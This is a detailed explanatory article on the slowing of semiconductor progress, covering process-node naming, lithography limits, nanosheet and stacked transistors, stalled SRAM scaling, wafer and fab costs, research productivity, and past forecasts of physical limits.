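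The 42 percent average for 2009–2013 also hides wide variation. The yearly estimates imply a fall of about 64 percent between 2010 and 2011, but only 22 percent between 2012 and 2013. A simpler calculation uses SPEC performance, measured in a way that gives fuller credit for several cores, and the average list price of new chips. Performance grew by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, and the average price fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these rates imply 45 percent more performance per dollar each year, or a 31 percent annual fall in the price of a given level of performance. The hedonic index fell faster because high performance carried a steep premium, which faded quickly as newer chips arrived. Around 2010, a chip that was 1 percent faster cost about 2.6 percent more.

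Even a sound price index is an imperfect guide to technology. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's profit margins on microprocessors had shrunk substantially, so technical progress may not explain all of the rapid fall in prices during the 1990s. Comparing later years with the 1990s can therefore exaggerate the slowdown. The official index is weak evidence that price-performance nearly stopped improving before 2012, but the slower growth in single-core performance appears in data that do not involve prices.

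Thompson and Spanuth's larger argument depends only on slower progress in general-purpose processors. A specialised chip may be much faster at one task, but its advantage lasts only until ordinary processors catch up. If ordinary processors improve by 52 percent a year, they close a tenfold lead in five and a half years. At 12 percent a year, they take 20 years, which gives a company far longer to recover the cost of designing the specialised chip. The slowdown strengthened the case for moving suitable work to other hardware, including the graphics processors that AI developers adopted.

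## Transistor density and its cost since 2012

Transistor density kept rising after clock speeds stalled, which let manufacturers fit more cores on a chip. Since about 2020 density has grown more slowly, at a moderate pace for logic circuits and hardly at all for the memory on the same chips. Wafers also cost much more than they used to, so a denser chip may not be cheaper per transistor.

### What "2 nm" means

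Until the mid-1990s, a process node was named after a real length, roughly that of a transistor's gate. Gates and wires then began to shrink at different rates, but manufacturers kept multiplying the number in the name by about 0.7 for each generation, as if every length had shrunk enough to double the density. Later the names stopped tracking density too. For example, the 16 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, reused the wiring of its 20 nm process and mainly changed the transistors.

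The gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next, and the metal pitch, which is the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest layer of wiring, are more informative than the process name. Intel's 18A process, named for 18 ångströms (1.8 nanometres) and in production since 2025, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a metal pitch of 32 nanometres. In the previous process, Intel 3, they were 50 and 30 nanometres. The number in the name fell by 40 percent, while the gate pitch stayed the same and the metal pitch grew slightly. Even in the laboratory, gates are far more than 2 nanometres apart. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) lists experimental stacked transistors from Samsung and Intel with gate pitches of 42 and 45 nanometres.

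Yet 18A is over 30 percent denser than Intel 3, according to Zuhair of the hardware site Wccftech. The gain came from shorter standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, and its height depends on how many wires and transistors must fit one above the other in the layout. Intel reduced the height of its densest cells from 210 to 160 nanometres, a ratio of 1.31. A simple four-transistor logic gate is three gate pitches wide, so in 18A it measures 150 by 160 nanometres, which gives a density of 167 million transistors per square millimetre.

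### How finely light can print

The smallest pattern a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on how wide a cone of light its lens can collect. Closely spaced lines on the mask split the light into separate beams. The lens has to collect at least two of these beams, which interfere to form the pattern on the wafer, because a single beam would light the wafer evenly and print no lines.

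For lines that repeat at a distance *p* on the wafer, the sines of the angles of neighbouring beams differ by λ/*p*, where λ is the wavelength. The numerical aperture (NA) is the sine of the steepest angle the lens can handle, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer. With one beam at each edge of the lens, the largest difference that fits is 2 × NA. Setting λ/*p* equal to that gives *p* = λ / (2 × NA). The half-pitch, the width of one line when lines and gaps are equal, is half of *p*:

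half-pitch = *k* × λ / NA, with *k* = 0.25

A single exposure cannot get below *k* = 0.25, and real machines stay somewhat above it.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at *k* = 0.25 | ASML's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm |

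Immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at this wavelength, which lets the numerical aperture exceed 1, the limit in air. Factories made finer patterns with these machines than the table allows by splitting a layer between several masks, or by coating the sides of each printed line and keeping only the coatings. The coating method doubles the number of lines, and doing it twice quadruples the number. Every extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

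EUV light avoids many of those steps, but air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror loses about 30 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections. TSMC began using EUV in volume in 2019 and Intel only in 2023.

High-aperture machines could in principle print (0.55/0.33)², or about 2.8, times as many features in the same area. The depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks by the same factor, so the wafer has to be flatter and the photoresist thinner. The optics also halve the area of one exposure, to 429 square millimetres. The largest AI chips are about twice that size, so their makers would have to join two exposures or split the design into smaller chips.

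Gates are still 50 nanometres apart because that space has to hold a gate, a contact to the source or drain, and insulating walls between them. Optics are not the limit, since EUV machines can print lines 26 nanometres apart. The gate cannot become much shorter unless it controls the channel better.

### Fins, sheets and wiring on the back

In the flat transistors of earlier decades, the gate covered only the top of the channel. When the channel was very short, the gate lost control of the part furthest away, and current leaked through there. In an interview published by ALLPCB, Julien Ryckaert of imec says such short-channel effects were the main reason for moving to three-dimensional transistors.

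Intel introduced the first mass-produced fin transistors with its 22 nm process in 2012. The channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers its two sides and top, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. A fin also carries more current for its area. Intel's first fins were 34 nanometres high, 8 wide and 60 apart, which gave 76 nanometres of channel surface for every 60 nanometres across the chip. In the 14 nm process, fins were 42 nanometres high and 42 apart, which gave 92 nanometres of channel surface for every 42 nanometres across the chip. A transistor that had needed three fins could now use two, so designers made cells shorter.

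A transistor cannot have fewer than one fin, and very tall fins are fragile. According to TechPowerUp, the next design divides the fin into stacked horizontal ribbons, or nanosheets, with the gate wrapped around each one. In a hypothetical transistor, three sheets that are each 30 nanometres wide and 5 nanometres thick would provide 210 nanometres of channel surface across 30 nanometres of chip width. Designers can also choose the width of a sheet freely, whereas they can widen the channel of a fin transistor only by adding whole fins.

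Samsung adopted this design first, in its 3 nm process of 2022. TSMC had used fins since its 16 nm process and replaced them at 2 nm, as Lammers reported from the 2024 International Electron Devices Meeting. Intel made the change with its 18A process. The 2026 highlights from VLSI Symposium describe experimental IBM nanosheets that need a gate-voltage change of about 70 millivolts to cut the current tenfold, close to the theoretical minimum of 60.

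Intel's 18A also moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. In older chips, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors, and the power wires have to be wide because thin wires lose more voltage. For 18A, the factory finishes the transistors and signal wires, turns the wafer over, grinds it very thin and makes the power contacts from behind. Cells can then be shorter because they no longer need room for power wires on the front, which is how 18A could become denser even though its wires are spaced slightly farther apart.

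TSMC's version comes with its A16 process. Compared with N2P, an improved form of TSMC's 2 nm process, A16 fits 8 to 10 percent more onto a chip and uses 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed. The conference highlights put mass production in the last quarter of 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that it has slipped to 2027. Power wiring on the back adds cost, so the first version of TSMC's next process, A14, omits it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*.

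### Density by generation

The table follows Intel's densest logic. Intel published the first three densities, and the last two are calculated from the 10 nm figure by comparing cell sizes.

| Intel process | Volume production | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | Cell height | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | 2012 | 90 nm | 80 nm | – | 15 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 70 nm | 52 nm | 399 nm | 37.5 |
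| 10 nm | 2019 | 54 nm | 36 nm | 272 nm | 101 |
| Intel 3 | 2024 | 50 nm | 30 nm | 210 nm | about 140 |
| 18A | 2025 | 50 nm | 32 nm | 160 nm | about 185 |

Transistor density doubled in 1.5 years between the first two processes. The doubling time then rose to 3.5 years up to 10 nm and 6.8 years from 10 nm to 18A.

Intel had planned its 10 nm process for 2016. It aimed for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process, more than the usual doubling, without using EUV light. The tightest wires had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, half the smallest an immersion machine can print, so Intel quadrupled the lines by repeated coating. It also switched some wires from copper to cobalt and placed contacts directly above the gates. With so many changes at once, too few chips worked. Intel shipped a few in 2018 and reached volume production in 2019, a year after TSMC's 7 nm process had matched it in density.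 If the process had arrived on time, density would have doubled every 1.5 years from 2012 to 2016. With the delay, it doubled every 2.6 years from 2012 to 2019.

TSMC publishes the ratio of transistor density between generations rather than the densities themselves, and it has changed what the ratio measures. Its older announcements compare logic density, while recent ones compare "chip density" for a mixture of 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits, as Tom's Hardware notes.

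| TSMC process | Volume production | Gain in logic density | Gain in chip density | Doubling time, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | – | – | – |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 2× | – | 4.0 years |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 2× | – | 2.0 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 1.6× | – | 1.5 years |
| 5 nm (N5) | 2020 | 1.8× | – | 2.4 years |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | 1.6× | 1.3× | 4.4 years |
| 2 nm (N2) | 2025 | about 1.3× (calculated) | 1.15× | about 5 years |

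The two recent chip-density figures come from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. The article labels the 1.3 figure as a comparison with the first 3 nm process, but the figure makes sense only as a comparison with 5 nm, because N3E is a slightly less dense version of that first 3 nm process.

The logic figure for N2 can be calculated from TSMC's mixture of logic, memory and analog circuits. A 1.15-fold gain in overall density shrinks the same chip to 87 percent of its old area. If memory became 10 percent denser and analog circuits did not shrink, those two parts take up 47 percent of the old area. That leaves 40 percent for logic that used to need 50, so logic became 1.26 times as dense. If memory did not improve either, logic must have become 1.35 times as dense.

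TSMC's logic density grew 11.5-fold in the nine years between its 28 nm and 5 nm processes, doubling every 2.6 years on average. From 2020 to 2025 it doubled only about every 4.7 years. Chip density grew just 1.5-fold over those five years, a rate that would double it in 8.6 years. If process names were actual lengths, going from "5 nm" to "2 nm" would have increased density 6.25-fold.

Transistor density would keep growing slowly under TSMC's plans. A14, which TSMC intends to produce from 2028, is about 1.2 times as dense as N2. At that rate, density would double in 11 years. A14's successor, A13, is a direct shrink that takes up 6 percent less area, according to TSMC (2026).

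A slow stretch is not unusual. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied the transistor density of the most advanced chips, mostly Intel's, from 1959 to 2013. They first fitted two phases of steady exponential growth, with density doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards, but this underestimated every data point since 1999. A series of six S-shaped curves fitted better. In each, density rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then barely changed for at least three.

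A model with six S-curves has 18 adjustable parameters and can fit almost any data. Burg and Ausubel compared models using a statistical score that penalises extra parameters, and the six-curve model still scored best, though only slightly better than a two-curve model. The two-curve model has a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre, almost ten times that ceiling. Burg and Ausubel expected one or two more waves of growth before density levels off, so the H100 does not contradict them, but it does show that such curves describe past waves better than they predict the size of the next one. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas in 2014, which makes the later record harder to check.

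### Memory that stopped shrinking

A large part of a modern processor is static random-access memory (SRAM), which holds the data in its caches. Each bit is stored in a cell of six transistors. Four of them form two circuits that hold each other in opposite states, and the other two connect the cell to the wires used to read and write it.

| TSMC process | Volume production | Area of the densest SRAM cell |
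|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 2015 | 0.070 µm² |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 0.042 µm² |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 0.027 µm² |
| 5 nm (N5) | 2020 | 0.021 µm² |
| 3 nm, first version (N3) | 2022 | 0.0199 µm² |
| 3 nm, main version (N3E) | 2023 | 0.021 µm² |
| 2 nm (N2) | 2025 | 0.021 µm² |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | below 0.017 µm² |

The number of SRAM cells that fit in a given area doubled every 2.9 years between 2015 and 2020, then stopped rising. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) called the historical rate of SRAM scaling "officially dead", though it still predicted smaller improvements.

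Logic kept shrinking partly because designers could remove fins from its transistors, but the densest memory cells already used one fin per transistor and had none to spare. Memory cells also tolerate less variation than logic because the two halves of a cell have to match closely, and random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink. A 100-megabyte cache has about 800 million cells, so a fault that affects one cell in a million would ruin about 800.

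Intel's SRAM cells kept shrinking longer because they started larger. They measured 0.0312 square micrometres in the Intel 7 process and 0.024 in Intel 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. In 18A they reached 0.021, the size TSMC had achieved by 2020, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel 18A Node SRAM Density On-Par with TSMC* (2025).

Both companies nevertheless announced record memory densities in February 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives 38.1 million bits per square millimetre for both. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* explains how TSMC raised density by 10 percent without changing the cell's size. When a processor reads a cell, the other cells on the same wire leak a little current, which limits how many cells can share the wire. Nanosheets leak less relative to the current they carry when on,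 so TSMC could put twice as many cells on each wire and needed fewer of the circuits that serve the wires. A square millimetre completely covered with cells of 0.021 square micrometres would hold 47.6 million bits. Cells now fill 80 percent of the area, up from about 73 percent. With the same cell, density could therefore rise by at most another 25 percent, even if the surrounding circuits took up no room.

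Tom's Hardware had earlier reported a smaller N2 cell of 0.0175 square micrometres. That is almost exactly the size one gets by assuming that the cell shrank by the same factor as the density rose. TSMC's presentation later gave 0.021.

The smaller A14 cell comes from a paper that TSMC is due to present at IEDM in San Francisco on 12 December 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), reports an area below 0.017 square micrometres and says yield is on track for production in 2028. Another Chinese site, 快科技, in *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), puts the reduction at more than 19 percent. That means about 24 percent more cells fit in the same area eight years after N5, a rate at which cell density takes 26 years to double.

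Memory limits how far a chip can shrink, much as sequential work limits how far a program can speed up under Amdahl's law. Suppose a 100-square-millimetre chip is half logic and half memory, and only the logic becomes twice as dense. The chip shrinks to 75 square millimetres, then to 62.5 after another doubling, but can never go below 50. Memory's share of the area rises from a half to two thirds and then to four fifths. Chipmakers can get round this by making the memory as a separate chip in an older, cheaper process and joining the two, as AMD does in some of its processors.

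### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

The claim that cost per transistor stopped falling after 28 nm dates from about 2014, when the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a logic gate would cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm. Milind Shah of Google presented data at IEDM in 2023 that showed almost no decline since 28 nm. Mark Bohr of Intel, however, argued in 2017 that Intel's cost per transistor was still falling at 14 and 10 nm because density rose faster than wafer cost. His 10 nm figure assumed a normal yield, which Intel did not reach for another two years.

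Wafer prices allow a rough test. In *AI Chips*, CSET estimated TSMC's 2020 wafer price for each process, and press reports put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. The table divides these prices by the logic densities and memory cell areas given above, taking the 28 nm memory cell as 0.127 square micrometres and assuming the same yield for every process.

| TSMC process | Price per wafer | Cost per logic transistor (28 nm = 100) | Cost per SRAM cell (28 nm = 100) |
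|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $2,891 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 nm | $3,984 | 69 | 76 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | 52 | 69 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 51 | 69 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 51 | 97 |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | 43 | 172 |

On these figures, the cost of logic kept falling for two generations after 28 nm and has fallen little since, while a bit of memory now costs 72 percent more than it did at 28 nm. Between 5 nm and 2 nm, TSMC's wafer price rose by a factor of 1.77 and the density of its standard mixture of circuits rose by a factor of 1.5, so the same chip would cost 18 percent more to make at 2 nm. The claim about 28 nm is therefore too early for logic but roughly right for chips with a lot of memory.

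The comparison is somewhat unfair to new processes because in 2020 TSMC had long since paid off most of its 28 nm equipment, while 5 nm was in its first year. Wafer prices also include profit. TSMC's gross margin rose from 46 percent in 2019 to about 60 percent in 2025, which would raise prices by 35 percent even if production costs stayed the same. Part of the increase at 2 nm may therefore reflect TSMC's strong market position. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) nevertheless says that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl", although demand for chips is higher than ever.

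### Factories and the companies that can afford them

Equipment accounts for most of the cost of a wafer. An EUV machine sells for around $200 million and a high-aperture one for nearly twice that, whereas Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million in the late 1990s. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, can process 50,000 wafers a month and has to pay for itself in five years. At full capacity, it makes three million wafers in that time, and each has to bring in $6,700 to cover the building and machines alone. At half capacity, each has to bring in $13,300.

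Rock's law holds that the price of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, as *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the economics of DNA analysis, explains. The price has actually risen more slowly, doubling every six or seven years. A factory cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and a leading-edge one cost about $20 billion to $30 billion in 2025. Rock's law would put the 2025 price at about $180 billion.

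Even so, few companies sell enough chips to fill such a factory. About 25 firms made the most advanced chips of the early 2000s. GlobalFoundries gave up on its 7 nm process in 2018, which left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel competing to make the most advanced chips. A customer that needs the densest process can now seek competing bids from at most three suppliers.

### The research behind each doubling

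Research has become more expensive too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat progress as the product of two quantities:

growth rate of density = research productivity × effective number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* assumes that Moore's law holds, with a doubling every two years, or a constant 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' total spending on research and development by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If spending grows 72-fold while wages quadruple, for example, the effective number of researchers has grown 18-fold. Because the growth rate is constant, research productivity must fall by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins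 fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8 percent a year, so the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to maintain the same growth rate.

Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes the same pattern in fields other than chips, and Nintil mentions a later study that found it outside the United States.

*Must-Read*, a commentary published by Equitable Growth, disputes this measure, arguing that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal when each doubling adds far more transistors than the one before. Measured by transistors added per square millimetre, research has become far more productive. Over 43 years of two-year doublings, density grows about three-million-fold, so with 18 times as many researchers, each adds roughly 160,000 times as much. Both calculations are correct, but forecasting doubling times requires the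 one based on growth rates, because the forecast depends on how much research the next doubling will take.

The measure of research effort is more open to doubt because chip companies also spend on processor design, software and lower power use, which don't necessarily raise density. If that share of their budgets has grown since the 1970s, the 18-fold figure is too high. But the figure also assumes constant growth in density, so it may be too low. If density was doubling only every 33 months by the end of the period, as in Burg and Ausubel's exponential fit, productivity fell about 25-fold.

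## How close circuits are to physical limits

The claim that hardware progress will soon end usually rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Atoms have a fixed size.
2. The parts of a transistor are already almost that small.
3. Engineers will therefore soon be unable to fit more transistors into the same area.
4. Computing will then stop improving.

Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* applies this reasoning to AI. It says graphics processors have become faster mainly because they have smaller transistors and more cores, and points out that transistors can shrink only so far. Even imec, which plans future chips with the manufacturers, writes in *Is Moore's law dead?* that traditional scaling is approaching its "physical and economic limits", though it expects other techniques to take over. Each step in the argument needs checking except the fixed size of atoms, which nobody disputes.

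### How small transistors are

The atoms in a silicon crystal form a pattern that repeats every 0.54 nanometres. The table measures parts of recent transistors in those repeats.

| Part | Size | Crystal repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates, Intel 18A | 50 nm | 92 |
| Distance between gates, TSMC 3 nm | 45 nm | 83 |
| Width of the tightest wires, Intel 18A | about 16 nm | 29 |
| Length of a gate, typical | about 15 nm | 28 |
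| Thickness of a nanosheet, typical | about 5 nm | 9 |

Across the surface of the chip, these parts are still much larger than atoms. In the simple logic gate from Intel's 18A process, each transistor covers 6,000 square nanometres, or about 20,000 squares of the crystal pattern. None of these dimensions fits CSET's description of the most advanced transistors as "only a few atoms wide".

The oxide under the transistor's gate did reach the atomic limit, but density kept rising. By the early 2000s this layer was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly two crystal repeats, and electrons leaked straight through it. In 2007 Intel replaced it with an insulator containing hafnium, which gives the gate the same control over the channel from a thicker layer.

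### What goes wrong first

Transistors run into trouble well before they shrink to a few atoms. An electron behaves partly like a wave, so it can pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over, an effect called tunnelling. The probability of getting through a barrier of width *r* is roughly

*P* = exp(−2*kr*)

where *k* describes how quickly the wave fades inside the barrier. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, estimated *k* at about 1 per nanometre for junctions in silicon. If that value also holds for the channel of a switched-off transistor, about one electron in 10 trillion gets through 15 nanometres, one in 500 million gets through 10 and one in 22,000 gets through 5. Heat, by comparison, lifts about one electron in 100,000 over a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, the energy an electron gains from 0.3 volts. Tunnelling would therefore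 become the larger source of leakage at just under 6 nanometres. Cooling the chip would barely reduce it, because tunnelling hardly depends on temperature.

This calculation is crude, since *k* varies with the material and the height of the barrier. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of the smallest possible gate that range from 0.5 to about 3 nanometres. But making a chip with billions of working transistors is much harder than making a single transistor that switches in a laboratory.

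The billions of transistors on a chip also have to be nearly alike. Manufacturers control the average concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon but not the number in each transistor. If the average number is *n*, the number in each transistor typically varies by √*n*, so the relative variation is greater in small transistors, which contain fewer atoms. Hoeneisen and Mead wanted an 80 percent chance that none of a million transistors would have an atom count more than 40 percent above or below the average. They found this takes an average of about 170 impurity atoms in the critical part of each transistor. The typical variation is then 13 atoms, or 8 percent, and a deviation of more than 40 percent, about five times as large, occurs in about two of every ten million transistors. For a chip with 80 billion transistors, the same standard requires only about 300 atoms in each.

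At the impurity concentration Hoeneisen and Mead used, a modern nanosheet 15 nanometres long, 30 wide and 5 thick would contain fewer than one impurity atom on average, so the number would vary from one transistor to the next. Engineers avoid this problem by leaving impurities out of the channel almost entirely, because a gate that surrounds a thin channel controls it well enough without them. Thickness still matters, because a 5-nanometre sheet has only about 37 layers of atoms, and one layer more or less changes its thickness by almost 3 percent.

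Wires are a more immediate obstacle. Their resistance rises as they shrink, as Dennard's group pointed out in 1974, and two effects raise it further in very thin wires. Electrons in copper normally travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, so in a narrower wire they also collide with its sides. Copper also needs a lining to stop it spreading into the surrounding insulator, and the lining conducts poorly. Suppose wires are twice as high as they are wide, with a 2-nanometre lining on the sides and bottom. Shrinking them from 11 to 7 nanometres wide reduces their total cross-section by a factor of 2.5 but that of the copper by a factor of 3.9, so resistance per unit length rises by a factor of 3.9 before counting the extra collisions.

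Chips would need wires of about that width in the late 2030s. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that imec expects the distance from one wire to the next to fall from 22 nanometres to between 12 and 16, which implies wires 6 to 8 nanometres wide. Six nanometres of copper is more than 16 repeating units of its crystal, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* warned in 2022 that wires would have to be only a few atoms thick. In an interview with two of its researchers, imec called the delay caused by resistance and capacitance a bottleneck, but said it had enough options to keep improving wires for ten years.

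Heat also limits how much of a chip can work at once. Nvidia's H100 gives off 700 watts from 814 square millimetres. Unless each switching operation used less energy, a denser version would have to run at a slower clock speed or leave more of its transistors idle, so the extra density could bring little gain in computing.

### Half a century of predicted limits

Hoeneisen and Mead made one of the first careful forecasts of how small transistors could get. A transistor fails if the depletion regions around its source and drain meet under the gate. Adding impurities narrows these regions, but the gate then needs a stronger field to turn the transistor on, and the oxide breaks down if the field is too strong. At the highest impurity concentration the oxide could tolerate, each region is 10 nanometres wide, so the channel must be at least 20 nanometres long. For a practical 2-volt transistor,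 they allowed only half the breakdown field and calculated a minimum channel length of 400 nanometres. They also ruled out oxides thinner than 5 nanometres because electrons would tunnel through them.

This gave a maximum of about 300,000 transistors per square millimetre, which the industry would have reached within a decade if counts had kept doubling every year. The H100 has about 98 million per square millimetre, over 300 times as many, and gates are now shorter than the predicted absolute minimum of 20 nanometres. Hoeneisen and Mead had said they were assuming flat transistors, silicon, silicon dioxide and circuits "as we know them today". Manufacturers later lowered the voltage and replaced both the oxide and the flat transistors. The forecast was optimistic for its time. Mead recalled in an interview, *Q&A*, that the limit was about a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought.

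Later developments supported part of the paper. It calculated that densely packed 2-volt circuits of an ordinary type would give off 2,000 watts per square centimetre, against 0.7 watts at 10 megahertz for circuits that draw current only when they switch. Manufacturers eventually changed to CMOS, which is a circuit of the second type.

Forecasters also repeatedly predicted the end of printing with light. In the 1980s, according to siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography*, the industry feared a "sub-micron barrier" and planned to switch to X-rays. SemiWiki says the X-ray effort rested mostly on a false belief that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres. Byte's *Limits of computing* (1997) put the limit at about 0.1 micrometres, on the grounds that the wavelength could not be larger than the smallest feature, although optical tricks could help somewhat. Immersion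 machines now print lines 0.038 micrometres wide, a fifth of the wavelength they use.

The industry's 2001 roadmap showed optical lithography close to its physical limits. In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, Levinson (2002) wrote that the 45 nm node would need a successor such as EUV unless someone invented a major improvement. Putting water under the lens proved to be such an improvement. It extended the use of optical lithography, and EUV did not enter volume production until 2019. Levinson's conditional forecast was reasonable, but a reader who overlooked the condition would have expected EUV more than a decade too early.

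Gordon Moore was more hopeful at a conference in February 2003. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) quotes him as saying, "Another decade is probably straightforward." He also warned about leakage, which he thought would require new designs and materials, and, according to eWEEK, told the engineers, "No exponential is forever." Transistor density kept growing for the next ten years, with the help of hafnium insulators and fin-shaped transistors, but clock speeds stalled within two years of the talk. Moore's forecast was right about transistor counts but would have been badly misleading as a forecast of processor speed.

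Some forecasts failed because engineers reached the goal another way. The researcher James Meindl, quoted in SpaceNews, said a chip with a trillion transistors would need channels about 10 nanometres long and 3 nanometres thick. Cerebras passed a trillion transistors with a coarser manufacturing process by making a chip almost as large as a wafer.

The most recent forecast concerns graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing in AI. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in speed. They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. In their model, transistors stop shrinking at a size between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and the number of cores stops growing once each core has as few transistors as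 it can work with. In the median case, transistors reach their limit around 2030 and cores around 2033. The model projects that performance will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 32-bit numbers.

It is too early to judge this forecast, but its treatment of size is doubtful. The model takes the transistor's size from the name of the process node because the two moved together in the past. On imec's roadmap, the generation named after 0.7 nanometres has gates 42 nanometres apart. The names also exaggerate how fast density rises. These errors push the forecast in opposite directions, so the dates could still turn out about right. The model also leaves out stacked chips and tensor cores, the circuits that GPUs use for most AI arithmetic. With its tensor cores, the H100 already reached almost 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in 2022, using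 16-bit numbers. The model's ceiling applies to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it is of little use for judging the limits of AI hardware.

### How much the failures prove

In most of these cases the physics was sound, but the forecasters wrongly assumed that one material, shape or method would stay the same. Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) uses the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography to question the idea that a technology's limits are predictable. Forecasts that all progress will stop on a certain date deserve little confidence, because they require ruling out inventions nobody has made yet.

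The failure of earlier forecasts doesn't mean the next one will fail too. People enjoy retelling failed predictions more than successful ones. The 1974 warning about leakage came true, the 60-millivolt limit has held in every ordinary transistor since, and oxide did become too thin to shrink. Forecasts that one particular quantity would stop improving have a much better record than forecasts of a general halt.

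Transistors also have less room to shrink than they used to. The features of Intel's 4004 were 10 micrometres wide, or more than 18,000 repeats of the silicon crystal. Going from there to a 15-nanometre gate took more than nine halvings, but two more would bring the gate below 4 nanometres, where tunnelling would be severe. Hoeneisen and Mead were wrong by a large factor partly because transistors still had that much room to shrink.

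In 2021, Veedrac argued that density could still rise a great deal. Veedrac's follow-up, *The pace of progress 4 years later*, reports that an industry roadmap has delayed wires with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033. The roadmap attributes the delay partly to other ways of saving area, such as moving power wires to the back of the chip, which made narrower wires less urgent. Veedrac could not tell whether shrinking had reached a plateau or engineers kept finding easier gains elsewhere.

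### Stacking transistors in pairs

Nearly all logic circuits combine n-channel and p-channel transistors, which normally lie side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up less of the chip's surface. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent.

imec's 2026 roadmap relies on this design from about 2033. The sizes in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The last column multiplies the distance between gates by the cell height and compares the resulting area with that of N2, the present generation. The "A" in the names again stands for ångströms.

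| Node | Expected | Transistor | Distance between gates | Cell height | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | nanosheet | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | nanosheet | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | nanosheet | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | stacked pair | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | stacked pair | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | stacked pair | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

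Logic density would therefore grow 3.2-fold in about 12 years, doubling every seven years. TSMC's logic density has doubled about every 4.7 years since 2020, so imec expects growth to slow further but not to stop. Almost all the gain would come from shorter cells. Gates would still be 39 nanometres, or 72 crystal repeats, apart in 2038. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) says gate spacing will face fundamental limits after A10. These limits come more from fitting a gate, its contacts and its insulation into the space than from the size of an atom.

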